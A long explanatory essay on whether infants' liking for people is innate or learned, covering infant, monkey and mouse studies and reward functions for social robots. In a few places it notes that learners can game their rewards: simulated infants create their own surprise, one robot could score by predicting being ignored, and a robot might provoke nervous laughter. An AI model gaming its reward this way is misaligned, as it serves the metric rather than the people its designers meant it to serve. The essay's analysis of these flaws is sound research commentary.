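Using eye movements as the response in an experiment like this avoids the need for instructions. In *Gaze-contingent reinforcement learning reveals incentive value of social signals*, Vernetti, Smith and Senju (2017) tested 64 adults and 64 children aged about three. Participants in the social condition saw two women looking down, one on each side of a picture of a television. When a participant looked at one of the women for 0.4 seconds, that woman responded. One smiled, said "hello" and turned towards the television, while the other frowned, said "hum" and turned away. One woman's response was always followed by six seconds of a cartoon, and the other's by a blank screen.

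The smiling woman brought the cartoon for half of these participants, and the frowning woman brought it for the rest. Other participants saw coloured spheres containing arrows. One sphere brightened, went "ding" and pointed towards the television, and the other darkened, went "dong" and pointed away. Each group of 16 people did 40 trials with a single combination.

When the smiling woman brought the cartoon, both children and adults chose her more often than chance in the last three of the four blocks of ten trials. When the frowning woman brought it, the children reliably chose her only in the third block and the adults only in the fourth. For the spheres, it made no difference whether the cartoon followed the "ding" or the "dong". Overall, participants chose correctly more often with the smiling woman than with the "ding" sphere, and less often with the frowning woman than with the "dong"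 sphere.

Vernetti and colleagues think that smiles have learned value because they tend to come before good things in everyday life. When the smiling woman was followed by a blank screen, participants slowly learned to choose the frowning woman instead. If smiles were rewarding in themselves, they argue, participants should still have drifted towards the smiling woman.

This argument doesn't account for the possibility that the cartoon is much more rewarding than the smile. Suppose a smile has an innate reward of 1 and a cartoon has a reward of 5. If the smiling woman brings the cartoon, choosing her gives a reward of 6 and choosing the frowning woman gives 0. If the frowning woman brings it, choosing her gives 5 and choosing the smiling woman gives 1. A learner would come to choose correctly in both cases, but more slowly in the second, where the gap is smaller. Vernetti and colleagues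 found this pattern, so their results fit an innate liking for smiles, a learned one, or a dislike of frowns. Even the children had already had three years to learn what smiles lead to.

Ishikawa, Senju and colleagues (2022), in *Physiological arousal explains infant gaze following in various social contexts*, studied gaze following in 41 infants aged six to nine months. One group watched a woman look to one side, where an object then appeared. For the other group, the object appeared on the opposite side. The infants later followed the woman's gaze more often if the object had appeared where she looked, and also if she first made eye contact. Both factors raised the infants' heart rate, and this rise statistically accounted for their effects on gaze following. The researchers treat heart rate as a sign that the infant expects a reward, but plain excitement raises it too.

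In a more direct test, Michel and colleagues showed four-month-olds an animation whenever the infants followed a person's gaze, and this reinforced gaze following. The reward was the animation, and the person was useful for finding it.

### Control over things

Infants also work for outcomes that don't involve people. In 1972, John S. Watson and Craig Ramey put a mobile over the cots of eight-week-olds for ten minutes a day over two weeks. A pressure-sensitive pillow made the mobile turn when the baby moved its head. These babies moved their heads more as the days went by, unlike babies whose mobile turned by itself. After several days, mothers of the babies who controlled the mobile reported that their babies were smiling and cooing at it.

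Watson suggested that infants come to care about people because people play games of action and response with them, while most objects around a young baby do not respond to anything it does. Psychologists had assumed the reverse, that infants enjoy these games because people play them. If he is right, much of what looks like social reward is a reward for control. The infants' smiling is weaker evidence than their head movements, since it comes from mothers' reports, but the idea doesn't depend on it. Carolyn Rovee-Collier found that two-month-olds kicked more when a ribbon connected one foot to a mobile, so that kicking made it move.

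In *Did I just do that?*, Keren-Portnoy, Daffern and colleagues (2021) tested whether infants would also vocalise for a reward with no social content. They showed 30 infants, aged about six and a half months, a tablet that displayed a moving, coloured shape whenever the infant made a sound. The shape appeared within 160 milliseconds, stayed for as long as the sound lasted and grew when the infant got louder. Another 30 infants each watched a recording of the display that an infant in the first group had produced.

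In the main comparison, infants who controlled the shapes vocalised 29 times on average over five minutes and the others 24 times, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each infant had vocalised beforehand. They then looked for learning within the session and found that 25 of the 30 infants who controlled the shapes vocalised more in the second half than in the first, compared with 14 of 29 in the other group. They thought of this test after looking at ten infants' results, but 16 of the remaining 20 also showed the increase, so the pattern was not limited to the infants who had suggested it. The evidence is still only suggestive, and the finding needs repeating with a test chosen in advance.

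Other experiments suggest that some outcomes work better than others. In Weisberg's experiment, infants who heard a door chime after each vocalisation vocalised less than those who got a smile, a touch and a "yeah". Haugan and McIntire (1972) responded to the sounds of 24 infants with imitation, baby food or stroking. Vocalising increased in all three groups, but only the imitation group vocalised significantly less once the responses stopped. So only imitation clearly acted as a reinforcer, though a baby who isn't hungry may not care much about food. The chime should have worked as well as the smile if control were all that mattered, so infants may have two sources of reward, one for control and one for something about the response itself.

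The response doesn't have to come from a human body. Dean (2024), in *Timely responses—even from a car—drive babies' learning*, describes experiments at Cornell University in which a remote-controlled car approached babies and played speech when they babbled. The babies came to expect the car to respond. Goldstein, whose laboratory made the car, suggests that a simple "contingency detector" may be all that babies have built in. Because the car played speech, the result doesn't establish that timing alone is enough. Diprossimo and colleagues (2026), in *Sense of agency in infant vocalisations*, found that infants vocalised more and more while an artificial agent imitated their sounds. When it stopped, they seemed to show an extinction burst, but this was not statistically significant.

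The timing of a response seems to matter more when infants take part in an exchange than when they watch one. Beier and Carey (2013) had infants watch an unfamiliar object respond to someone else. The infants treated the object as an agent with intentions only in some conditions, apparently those in which the exchange looked like a social interaction. Earlier research had suggested that when an object responds to infants' own behaviour, the contingency is enough for them to treat it as an agent.

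### A preference for imperfect contingency

Gergely and Watson (1999) proposed that the kind of responsiveness infants prefer changes at about three months. In their account, very young infants look for *perfect contingency*, where an event follows every time they act. This helps them learn which parts of the world are their own body. It would also make them more interested in their bodies than in their parents, because a baby controls its own legs better than it controls any person. Infants then switch to preferring events that depend strongly but imperfectly on what they do. Since parents respond often but not always, this would turn infants towards people without requiring any innate idea of what a person is.

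The proposal draws on an experiment by Bahrick and Watson (1985), who showed infants a live video of their own moving legs beside a video of legs whose movements were unrelated to theirs. Five-month-olds looked longer at the unrelated legs. Three-month-olds had no preference as a group, perhaps because only some had already switched to preferring the unrelated legs. The result shows only that older infants look less at a video that is perfectly contingent on their movements. It doesn't show that they prefer an imperfect response to none, because the other video didn't respond to them at all. Looking longer is also weak evidence of reward.

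The shapes on the tablet followed almost every sound the infants made, but Gergely and Watson propose that infants of this age should have lost interest in perfect contingency. The lack of an overall difference in vocalising fits their proposal, but the increase during the session does not. Perhaps infants who have lost this general interest still enjoy perfect control when it is new to them.

Parents' behaviour seems to fall in the range the proposal requires. Gros-Louis and colleagues found that mothers responded to 73% of their infants' vocalisations within two seconds. That figure overstates the contingency if the mothers also talked and smiled a lot at other times, so a fair measure has to compare their behaviour after vocalisations with their behaviour at other times. Hafen made this kind of comparison for 23 infants in three nurseries, using five-second intervals. In one nursery, adults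 interacted with an infant in 41% of all intervals and in 49% of those just after a vocalisation. In another, the figures were 21% and 13%, so infants there were less likely to get attention just after making a sound than at other times. Those infants had little chance to learn from the staff that babbling makes people respond, and a machine that learned to value people through contingency would have the same problem with inattentive users.

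## Whether social reward is innate or learned

An infant who babbles for an adult's attention may have been born liking attention, may have learned to like it over thousands of feeds and cuddles, or may simply enjoy making something interesting happen. These explanations lead to different predictions.

If infants have a dedicated social drive, contact with people should be rewarding before it predicts anything else they want, and should stay rewarding after it stops predicting those things. The brain should also register a lack of company separately from a lack of food.

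If the value infants place on people is entirely learned, infants should grow fond of whoever or whatever brings them food and comfort, even a machine. Their fondness should depend on how reliable the care is and fade some time after it ends.

If infants like people only because they are curious or want control, they should like an equally lively and responsive object just as much, as their efforts to control mobiles and screens suggest. They should also lose interest in a person as that person becomes predictable, and they should have no reason to love something that does nothing.

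### Cloth and wire mothers

Most psychologists in the 1950s thought social reward was learned. Harlow (1958), in *The Nature of Love*, described the usual view that hunger, thirst, pain and a few other drives are basic, and that a baby comes to love its mother because she relieves them. He doubted this because learned values usually fade quickly once the reward stops, while affection for a mother can last a lifetime.

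Harlow took eight newborn macaques from their mothers and gave each of them two heated substitute mothers. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, and the other was a wire-mesh frame. Four of the monkeys got their milk from the cloth mother and the other four from the wire mother.

Harlow's infant monkeys spent far more time on the cloth mother than on the wire mother throughout 165 days of testing, whichever one gave them milk. Those fed by the wire mother spent less time with her as they grew older, although they had more and more chances to learn that she fed them. When Harlow frightened the monkeys with a moving toy bear, they went to the cloth mother whether or not she gave milk. He later separated the first four monkeys from both mothers. For six months afterwards, they opened a door to look at the cloth mother more often than to look at the wire mother or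 an empty box.

Infant monkeys' preference for a cloth mother over a wire mother that fed them is strong evidence that milk was not the main source of their attachment. It also counts against curiosity and control as the source, because the cloth mother never moved or responded. But it does not show that the infants had a drive directed at other monkeys, since the cloth mother was a padded block of wood. They may have had an innate liking for soft contact and learned to value the object that provided it.

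Harlow's control animals suggest that learning played a part. In a strange room, the cloth mother halved the signs of distress in monkeys that had grown up with it, while a loose cloth nappy never calmed them. Four monkeys raised without any substitute mother were slightly more distressed when the cloth mother was there. Harlow (1959) adds in *Love in Infant Monkeys* that monkeys deprived of a substitute mother for their first eight months later got much less reassurance from one and seemed unable to form a lasting bond. Any innate tendency in these monkeys did not produce attachment without early experience.

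Infants may value their mothers for warmth as well as food. *A theory of social thermoregulation in human primates* describes a monkey that became less affectionate and explored less when researchers replaced its warm substitute mother with a cold one. It recovered when the warm one returned. Another monkey, raised with a cold substitute, never became as affectionate. Each of these observations comes from a single animal.

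### Valuing whoever regulates the body

In 2018, the neuroscientist Shir Atzil and colleagues proposed a broader version of the learned-value explanation. They start from *allostasis*, the process by which the brain anticipates the body's needs and prepares to meet them. A newborn can't feed or warm itself and struggles to calm down alone, so it depends on caregivers for much of its allostasis.

On one account, social reward is learned. A hungry baby cries, someone feeds it, and the relief is rewarding. The same face, smell and voice accompany the relief each time, so the baby's brain learns to predict relief from them. The caregiver becomes rewarding in her own right, and the baby then grows more interested in social contact. This account doesn't require anything specifically social in the newborn's brain, because babies are so helpless that other people are present whenever a newborn feels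 better.

Atzil and colleagues express the learning as a rule for updating predictions:

new prediction = old prediction + τ × (what happened − old prediction)

The number τ sets how much weight the brain gives to the error. Suppose τ is 0.2 and a baby at first expects no relief when its mother appears, but she brings 10 units of relief at each feed. The baby's expectation rises to 2 after the first feed, 3.6 after the second and 4.88 after the third. If she brings relief only half the time, the expectation eventually hovers around 5. Atzil and colleagues therefore expect children to have more trouble learning to value people when care is inconsistent, as it may be when a parent is depressed.

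Much of Atzil and colleagues' evidence comes from brain imaging. Adults use two large networks in the cortex both for social tasks and for regulating the body, and newborns have neither in its mature form. The main parts of one network do not become synchronised until about six months of age. Atzil and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers moved female rat pups from inattentive mothers to attentive ones. These pups grew up to be attentive mothers themselves.

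An innate drive could still exist. Morton and Johnson place their face detector beneath the cortex, and hunger and thirst depend heavily on the *hypothalamus*, a small region deep in the brain. A social drive there could work long before the cortical networks mature. The rats' upbringing clearly affected how they cared for their young, but perhaps by strengthening or weakening a drive they already had.

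Harlow's monkeys also make the two explanations harder to separate. Both substitute mothers were warm, and milk made little difference, so a defender of Atzil's account would have to say that soft contact regulates the body by calming it. But if soft contact calms a newborn without any learning, the newborn has an innate reward for something that usually comes from another animal. The disagreement is then about whether the innate reward responds to softness and warmth or to something closer to the presence of a mother.

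### A voice learned before the first feed

None of the three explanations fully fits newborns' preference for their mother's voice. They probably learn it before birth, when the mother's body supplies food and warmth whether or not she is speaking, so her voice does not predict relief.

Feeding after birth may have contributed to newborns' preference for their mother's voice, but it can't explain why they sucked more to hear a stranger recite a rhyme they had heard before birth. Familiarity itself may be rewarding to newborns, or early experience may set the target of an innate drive, as when a newly hatched chick follows the first large moving thing it sees. In either case the preference is learned, but not because the voice led to some other reward.

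A simple reward for novelty would produce the opposite preference, since a stranger's voice is newer to the baby than its mother's. A reward for progress in prediction is harder to rule out, because a baby may learn more easily from a partly familiar sound than from a completely new one.

### Neurons that respond to isolation

If company is a need like food, an animal that has gone without it for longer should want more of it. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, tested this by separating adult female mice from their sisters. The longer the mice had been alone, up to five days, the more time they spent together when they met again. An hour of company satisfied the need that had built up over five days.

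The researchers found two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus, one active while a mouse was alone and the other active during a reunion. Neither going without food nor physical restraint activated either group. When the researchers used light to switch on the isolation neurons in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. Mice avoided a chamber where the researchers switched on these neurons, which suggests that the activity feels unpleasant. They preferred a chamber where the researchers switched on the reunion neurons. Reunions also released dopamine in a part of the brain associated with reward.

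This looks much like a drive, with a penalty for isolation and a reward for company. Touch was the main signal. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider, but could not touch them, were as eager for contact afterwards as mice that had been completely alone. Isolated mice preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one, and running through the cloth tunnel 30 times made them less eager for company. The cloth inhibited more than 90% of the isolation neurons and excited about 35% of the reunion neurons, so it seems to act on the circuit as a partial substitute for another mouse. However, the preference for cloth appeared in a strain that is highly sensitive to isolation, and not in a less sensitive strain.

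These mice were adults that had grown up with other mice, so the experiment can't show whether the drive is innate. *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* (Zhao, Chae and colleagues, 2025) also traces sociability after isolation to the hypothalamus, with effects that depend on the animal's sex and the situation. Evidence from mouse pups is more relevant.

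AgRP neurons, also in the hypothalamus, make adult mice hungry. According to the 2026 review *Attachment Theory*, separation from the mother activates these neurons in young pups, and warmth or her return quietens them, but milk does not. Activating the neurons makes pups call and brings the pups more attention from their mother. *Age-specific regulation of sociability by hypothalamic Agrp neurons* reports that isolation still activates these neurons from weaning through adolescence. Inhibiting them made isolated young mice less sociable but did not have this effect on adults.

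If pups wanted their mother only because she brought milk, the neurons that drive the search for her should respond to milk. Their response to warmth fits Atzil's account better, since young pups can't keep themselves warm. But in juveniles, these neurons also became less active when the mice met siblings or certain other mice, though not when they met an unfamiliar adult male. This drop in activity depended on the mice's sense of smell. That looks more like recognition of suitable company than relief from cold.

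Early touch can also change how social a mouse is later. *Attachment Theory* describes an experiment in which researchers gently stroked 15-day-old pups with a cotton ball, four times a day for three to five days. As adults, these mice explored other mice more and preferred cotton bedding to their usual bedding. Neither faster stroking nor handling without stroking had these effects. Gentle stroking also did not have them in mice without oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding.

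Gentle touch therefore seems to be rewarding early on, and the cotton gained value from it through learning. But even the calming effect of touch may depend on experience. *Early-life maternal care is required for the typical development of calming responses* found that stroking isolated pups lowered a stress hormone, but that calming responses like this develop normally only in pups that have received maternal care.

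Oxytocin also seems to help pups seek the mother. According to *Attachment Theory*, separation from the mother activates oxytocin neurons in 15-day-old pups, and the pups need this activity to seek closeness when reunited with her. But researchers know far less about oxytocin in early life than in adults, as Zelmanoff, Bornstein and colleagues note in *Oxytocin signaling regulates maternally directed behavior during early life* (2025).

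Poor care changes how pups respond to their mother but doesn't destroy their bond with her. When rodent mothers have too little bedding, they care for their pups erratically and sometimes step on them or drag them. In one such experiment, about half of the mouse pups approached their mother abnormally at 13 days old, but at 18 days the pups still strongly preferred her to an unfamiliar object. This preference might reflect an innate drive, or the pups might have learned it because their mothers continued to feed and warm them.

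The resemblance to hunger is weaker over longer periods. *Extended amygdala orchestrates social motivation in socially isolated mice* (Grammer, Dryer and colleagues, 2026) found that prolonged isolation made young mice more afraid of others and less motivated to approach them. A drive that simply built up until satisfied would have the opposite effect.

The most plausible reading of the animal evidence is that mammals innately find a few simple signs of company rewarding, especially touch and warmth, and that early experience determines how strong these rewards become and whom the animal seeks out. There is much weaker evidence that smiles or spoken replies are innately rewarding, though these are the cues an engineer could most easily give a machine without skin.

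### A curious infant in a room with two balls

Computer simulations allow a cleaner test of the curiosity explanation, because the programmer knows what the learner finds rewarding. In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) put a simulated infant in a closed room with a caregiver and two balls. The infant could turn, move forwards or backwards, and rotate its two arms. It received no reward for food, comfort or company.

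The scripted caregiver watched the infant until the infant "pointed" by facing something with an arm straight out for half a second. If the infant pointed at the caregiver, the caregiver played hide and seek by moving behind the infant. If the infant pointed at the pink ball, the caregiver rolled it to the infant, and if the infant pointed at the green ball, the caregiver threw it around the room. If the infant never pointed, the caregiver stood and watched until the room reset after 200 seconds.

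The infant had a *world model*, a neural network that learned to predict what it would observe next. Doyle and colleagues compared several curiosity rewards:

- **Surprise**, which they call the adversarial reward, equals the world model's prediction error. The error is the sum of the squared differences between what the model predicted and what the infant observed.
- **Disagreement** measures uncertainty. Ten networks predict the next observation, and the reward is the variance of their predictions. If all ten expect the ball in the same place the reward is zero, and if they expect it in different places the reward is high.
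- **Random network distillation** measures novelty. One network learns to imitate another whose random settings never change. It imitates well on familiar observations, so a large error indicates something new.
- **Learning progress** is the old model's error minus the current model's error. In δ-progress, the old model is a copy from a fixed number of steps ago. In γ-progress, it is a running average of earlier versions.

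Doyle and colleagues trained three infants with each reward for 20 million steps and compared them with infants that acted at random. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the infant started each game.

| Reward | Hide and seek | Rolling | Chasing | Any game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random action) | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 |
| Surprise | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 |
| Disagreement | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 |
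| Random network distillation | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 |
| δ-progress | 23 | 14 | 4 | 42 |
| γ-progress | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

Two kinds of curiosity led the infant to start a game in about nine out of ten episodes, but not every kind did. The γ-progress infants started games less often than the random ones. The surprise infants stayed surprised by knocking the ball back and forth between their own arms, a motion their world model never learned to predict well.

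The totals also overstate how social the infants were, because two of the three games began with pointing at a ball. Infants rewarded for novelty pointed at the caregiver to start hide and seek in only 15% of episodes, half the rate of the random infants. Ball games may have left less time for hide and seek, but these figures are not evidence that the infants were especially interested in the caregiver. They may have been interested in moving balls, which the caregiver could throw.

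In a second experiment, Doyle and colleagues used the disagreement reward and varied the chance that the caregiver would respond in an episode from 1% to 99%. Infants with unresponsive caregivers mostly explored their own bodies. Those with responsive caregivers got much better at predicting the balls and the caregiver in the complicated situations that such caregivers create, and lost only a little accuracy in simpler ones. This supports the weak form of the proposal to copy infants, in which people make a learner's experience more useful. It also suggests that a responsive partner can do this even if the learner has no built-in liking for people.

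The setup made the result more likely. The room contained only one caregiver and two balls to investigate, and the caregiver always waited for the infant to begin. The infant also did not have to recognise anyone, because the program supplied the position, orientation and speed of whatever was in view.

### Attachment and shoaling without a social drive

Zhou, Cross and colleagues (2024), in *Does Infantile Attachment Require Intrinsic Reward?*, simulated attachment in a world made of a single line of squares. One group of infants received a built-in reward for staying near the caregiver. The other was rewarded only by what the caregiver and the environment provided. In preliminary results, infants without the built-in reward still developed attachment-like behaviour. Adding it made some of the infants' overall behaviour more realistic but distorted the patterns within subgroups. The simulation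 is closest to the learned-value explanation and assumes its main premise, that what caregivers provide is rewarding.

In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) tested curiosity on a harder learning problem. Each artificial fish saw its virtual tank through a camera on its head and had to learn from the raw images. With all four curiosity rewards the researchers tried, fish raised together learned to stay close to each other.

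They compared the artificial fish with young zebrafish, using a simple formula. If a fish has *N*₁ fish on one side and *N*₂ on the other, the probability that it turns towards the first side is

*p* × *N*₁/(*N*₁ + *N*₂) + (1 − *p*) × ½

Here *p* is the share of time the fish spends responding to others, and the rest of the time it turns at random. In zebrafish, *p* rises from 0.01 at six days old to 0.47 at 24 days and 0.54 in adults. An adult with three fish on one side and none on the other therefore turns towards them 77% of the time, 54% in response to them and 23% by chance. The artificial fish also started out behaving randomly, and ended with values of *p* at least as high as an adult zebrafish's.

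McGraw and colleagues raised four orange artificial fish in one tank and four blue ones in another. When they let each fish choose between the two colours, most spent almost all their time near the colour they had grown up with. Real zebrafish in a similar experiment spent about 62% of their time with the familiar kind. Artificial fish raised alone showed little or no preference. The preference was also weaker when the researchers cut the curiosity reward to a thousandth of its usual strength. In an earlier simulation, *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021), agents likewise formed groups only when they had grown up together, and did not form them when curiosity was weak.

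According to McGraw and colleagues, a curious young fish learns to keep other fish in view because they are the least predictable things in its surroundings. But this doesn't explain why it would choose the *familiar* colour, since fish of a new colour should be more interesting. The reason is probably that the researchers switched off learning before the test, so the fish were repeating habits formed in the rearing tank rather than seeking new information. The researchers defend this as an imitation of the critical periods in animals, after which some kinds of learning slow or stop. Even so, the social preference depends on a feature they added to the curiosity reward, whereas human newborns prefer their mother's voice while they are still learning very quickly.

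McGraw and colleagues conclude that specialised mechanisms for social behaviour need not have evolved, because general ones are sufficient. They may be right about fish in a tank, but evolution could have produced a specialised drive even if animals could have managed without it. A simulated baby rewarded for milk could presumably learn to suck by trial and error, but real babies are born with a sucking reflex, and a newborn without one might starve before it learned. An innate social drive could save time in the same way. Doyle's artificial infants trained for the equivalent of 23 days without sleep, whereas human newborns follow a drawing of a face within minutes of birth.

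To find out which explanation is true of infants, researchers need situations in which a curious learner and an attached one would behave differently. Harlow created one by showing monkeys a moving toy bear. The bear was new, and the monkeys could learn more from it than from a cloth-covered block they had known all their lives, but they ran to the block, as an attached learner would.

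## Computing reward from faces, voices and contingent responses

Whether infants' liking for people is innate or learned, an engineer who wants to copy it has to turn camera images and sound into a number. The simplest way is to score each cue from 0 to 1 and add up the scores:

reward = *w*₁ × face + *w*₂ × voice + *w*₃ × gaze + *w*₄ × contingency

The weights, *w*₁ to *w*₄, set how much each cue counts. A program can score the first three cues from what the camera and microphone pick up at that moment. Contingency is harder to score because it also depends on what the learner has just done.

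### Faces, voices and gaze

Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, describe a robotic head that learned where to point its camera. Its designers, Lathuilière and colleagues, gave it this reward:

reward = faces in view + α × speakers in view

If α is 2, one person talking gives a reward of 3, the same as three silent people. The robot gets this reward even if the people aren't looking at it or talking to it. A designer might not need a face term where people move more than anything else around them. *Deep Curiosity Loops in Social Environments* (Barkan and Gordon, 2018) trained a network on a television sitcom with only a curiosity reward, and the network learned to assign high value to faces and hands because they moved most.

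To compute the gaze term, a program has to find the eyes and judge whether they point at the camera. It could reasonably start by looking for the iris pattern that may attract newborns to direct gaze. Akalin and Loutfi describe a robot by Ahmed Qureshi and colleagues with a detector for eye contact, smiles and handshakes. However, the robot was rewarded for *predicting* these events. It got 1 for predicting all three correctly and −0.1 for getting all three wrong, so it could presumably earn full reward by correctly predicting that a passer-by would ignore it.

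The group's earlier experiment, *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), shows how much the reward values affect behaviour. The humanoid robot Pepper could wait, look at a person, wave or offer its hand, and it received a reward of 1 for a successful handshake. It always tried to shake hands when there was no penalty for failure, but tried less often when the penalty was 1. This is expected, because counting only the immediate reward, a penalty of 1 makes offering a hand worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50%. A penalty of 0.1 lowers that threshold to about 9%. Of the five penalties the researchers tried, 0.1 gave the most accurate behaviour on their test data.

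### Measuring contingency

The usual measure of contingency is a difference between two probabilities:

contingency = P(response | action) − P(response | no action)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a parent speaks just after 70% of a baby's sounds, and in 20% of equally long periods when the baby has been quiet. The contingency is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. A toy that squeaks after every sound and at no other time scores 1. A radio that plays speech half the time scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

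The learner has to estimate these probabilities from experience. With ten sounds and ten quiet periods, the estimate for the radio will typically be off by about 0.22, so a learner will often find a contingency that isn't there. With a hundred of each, the typical error falls to 0.07, but the parent may leave the room before the learner has collected that many.

Delayed replies add to the difficulty. *Detecting contingencies* (Butko and Movellan, 2010) describes trials in which four people, aged four to 35, answered a machine that made sounds at random intervals. Replies were most common about 1.3 seconds after the machine's sound ended, so the researchers counted a sound as a possible reply if it came between 0.8 and 2.4 seconds after the machine's own. A shorter window would miss slow replies, and a much longer one would include unrelated noise.

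The microphone also picked up the machine's own voice, about a third of a second after the command to make a sound. Unless the program ignores it, the machine itself will seem to be the most responsive thing in the room.

A difference in probabilities can also mislead if the learner tends to act at particular moments. If it babbles mostly when adults are already chatting, speech will follow its babbling even though nobody is listening. Babbling at random times avoids this problem. Another approach is *transfer entropy*, which measures how much the learner's actions help to predict the other person's behaviour beyond what that person's past behaviour already predicts. *Reproducing Interaction Contingency Toward Open-Ended Development of Social Actions* (Sumioka, Yoshikawa and Asada, 2010) used a measure of this kind in simulations of a robot learning to share attention with a caregiver.

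### Movellan's contingency detector

In 1986, Javier Movellan and John S. Watson sat ten-month-olds in front of a robot whose head was a box with geometric patterns on its sides. The robot responded to some infants' vocalisations with sounds. For other infants, it repeated exactly what it had done for a matched infant, whatever they did. The infants who got real responses vocalised five times as much, and they looked where the robot turned.

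In *An Infomax Controller for Real Time Detection of Social Contingency*, Movellan analyses 43 seconds of one infant's session with a robot. The infant, "Baby-9", vocalised seven times, pausing after each one. Most people who watch the video think he knew by the third or fourth vocalisation that the robot was answering him.

Movellan built a program for the same problem, detecting whether someone is answering, using only a microphone that reports whether there is sound and a loudspeaker that makes one noise. The program counts how often it detects sound in the period when a reply could arrive, and how often at other times. Sound should be equally likely in both periods if nobody is answering, but the rates can differ if someone is. The program uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that someone is answering.

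Suppose this probability starts at 1%, as in Movellan's simulation, and every babble gets a reply. For simplicity, assume each babble provides one observation from the reply period and two from the background, which is always silent. The probability then rises to 23% after three replies, 59% after four and 88% after five. Movellan's more detailed simulation also passed 50% at the fourth reply, about 30 seconds after the start. So Baby-9 had enough evidence, or very nearly enough, to reach his apparent conclusion as quickly as he did.

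The program's reward is the negative of its uncertainty, measured in bits. When the probability that someone is answering is 50%, the reward is −1. At 99% or 1%, it is −0.08. Butko and Movellan note that a baby with this reward would be just as happy to discover that nobody was responding as to discover that somebody was. This makes it a curiosity reward about one question rather than a social reward. An engineer who wanted a machine to enjoy company could keep the detector and reward the machine for a high probability that someone is answering, or for a high contingency.

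With Movellan's reward, the best strategy is to make a sound, wait until the reply period is over, and make another only when the reply rate has become much more uncertain than the background rate. In the simulation, the sounds were 5.92 seconds apart on average, compared with 5.83 seconds for Baby-9. Nobody had programmed this turn-taking. But the comparison involves one baby, whom the researchers chose for his striking behaviour, so it can't show that infants in general use the same strategy.

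Butko and Movellan also showed that a simulated learner could learn by trial and error a strategy 99.5% as good as the best one. This took 60,000 vocalisations, which they estimate is about what an infant produces in ten months. The learner has to look ahead because its own voice briefly stops it from hearing anything useful, so a learner that optimised only for the next moment would never vocalise.

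The program ran on a small humanoid robot called RobovieM and could detect within three or four vocalisations whether someone was answering, even in a noisy office. Movellan acknowledges that he only demonstrated this and did not evaluate it quantitatively.

The detector failed when people spoke first, as they often do on meeting a robot, for example by saying "Hello, robot". Tanaka and Movellan, in *A Barebones Communicative Robot Based on Social Contingency and Infomax Control*, explain that the program treated such greetings as a rise in background noise, and the best response to background noise was to stay quiet. The program also assumed that a responsive person was either there throughout or not there at all. They proposed a version that learns from examples how people start and stop interacting, but had only preliminary results.

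### Learning what people look like from their replies

A machine could also use a contingency detector to learn to recognise people, so the engineer wouldn't have to supply a face detector. In *Learning about Humans During the First 6 Minutes of Life*, Butko, Fasel and Movellan put the program in a baby-like robot and asked members of their laboratory to interact with it now and then. The robot labelled each camera image according to whether it had detected a contingent sound at the time. The labels were often wrong, as 30% of the images taken during contingent sound contained no people and 5% of the others contained people.

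In less than six minutes the robot learned to locate people in new images. It also preferred drawings of faces to other drawings, though it had never seen a drawn face. The researchers suggest that newborns might learn their preference for faces equally fast, which would weaken the case for an innate face detector. This could explain the preference in babies tested more than half an hour after birth, but it is a poor explanation for Goren and colleagues' much younger babies, who had hardly seen a face. It is also unclear whether a newborn has exchanged enough sounds with anyone by then to have useful labels.

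An engineer can use a built-in face detector or one that learns from contingency. The built-in detector works immediately, but it also responds to photographs of faces. The learned detector starts with no model of what people look like and learns to detect whatever responds to it. In a laboratory where colleagues responded to it, it learned to detect people.

### A reward function inspired by evolution

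*A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics* (Kingsford, 2022) is the most explicit attempt to write infants' social cues into a reward function. Robots learn slowly by trial and error, and engineers can't speed this up with simulations because they can't simulate people well enough. Kingsford argues that a robot with fewer built-in cues than a human would need too much experience to learn social skills, while one with more might only learn the solution its designer had in mind.

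His *Social Reward Function* combines estimates of the emotions in people's faces and voices:

reward = *k*₁ × (weighted sum of emotions in the face) + *k*₂ × (weighted sum of emotions in the voice)

The weights inside the brackets determine how good or bad each of seven emotions is, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ determine how much faces and voices count. The software also gives some reward when a person is present. Kingsford thinks touch is probably rewarding too, but he left it out because the shape of some robots would invite more touching than others.

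Kingsford chose these cues from a list of abilities that he takes to be innate, such as detecting faces and recognising some expressions. His evidence mostly concerns recognition, but an infant can recognise a smile without finding it rewarding. He also assumes that what infants can do comes largely from evolution, because they have had so little experience. Newborns' preference for their mother's voice is a counterexample, and he also says that infants probably learn to recognise emotion in voices before birth.

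To test the function, Kingsford took 437 ten-second clips from YouTube videos of people interacting, in scenes such as debates and interviews. Each clip had a human rating, from −2 to +2, of how much a robot should be rewarded for causing that scene. The function's rewards correlated with these ratings at 0.49. The correlation was 0.486 with faces alone and 0.14 with voices alone, so the voice component added almost nothing. In separate tests, the program that classified emotions from faces was right 69% of the time, while those that used voices were right about a third of the time.

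The average reward was −0.26 for strongly negative clips and 0.22 for strongly positive ones, so the two extremes were in the right order. But neutral clips averaged −0.09, lower than the −0.03 for slightly negative ones. The software often mistook lively speech for anger or fear, so a robot that learned from these rewards might avoid ordinary lively conversation.

Kingsford had planned to study people interacting with robots, but COVID restrictions prevented it. He did not train a robot with the function, so his results show only that it roughly agrees with human ratings of videos. The function also has no contingency term. If two people laugh at each other's jokes while a robot stands in the corner, the robot gets the same reward as if it had told the jokes. Kingsford recognises that a robot might exploit the function, for instance by provoking nervous laughter.

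### An invented example with three cues

Adding a contingency term alone does not solve the problem. For example, a hypothetical reward function could give weights of 0.3 to a face, 0.3 to a voice and 0.4 to contingency. A busy caregiver who is in view half the time, talks 30% of the time and has a contingency of 0.5 would score 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.44. The table compares her with a looped video of someone talking, a toy that squeaks whenever the learner makes a sound, and an animated face that always talks and responds.

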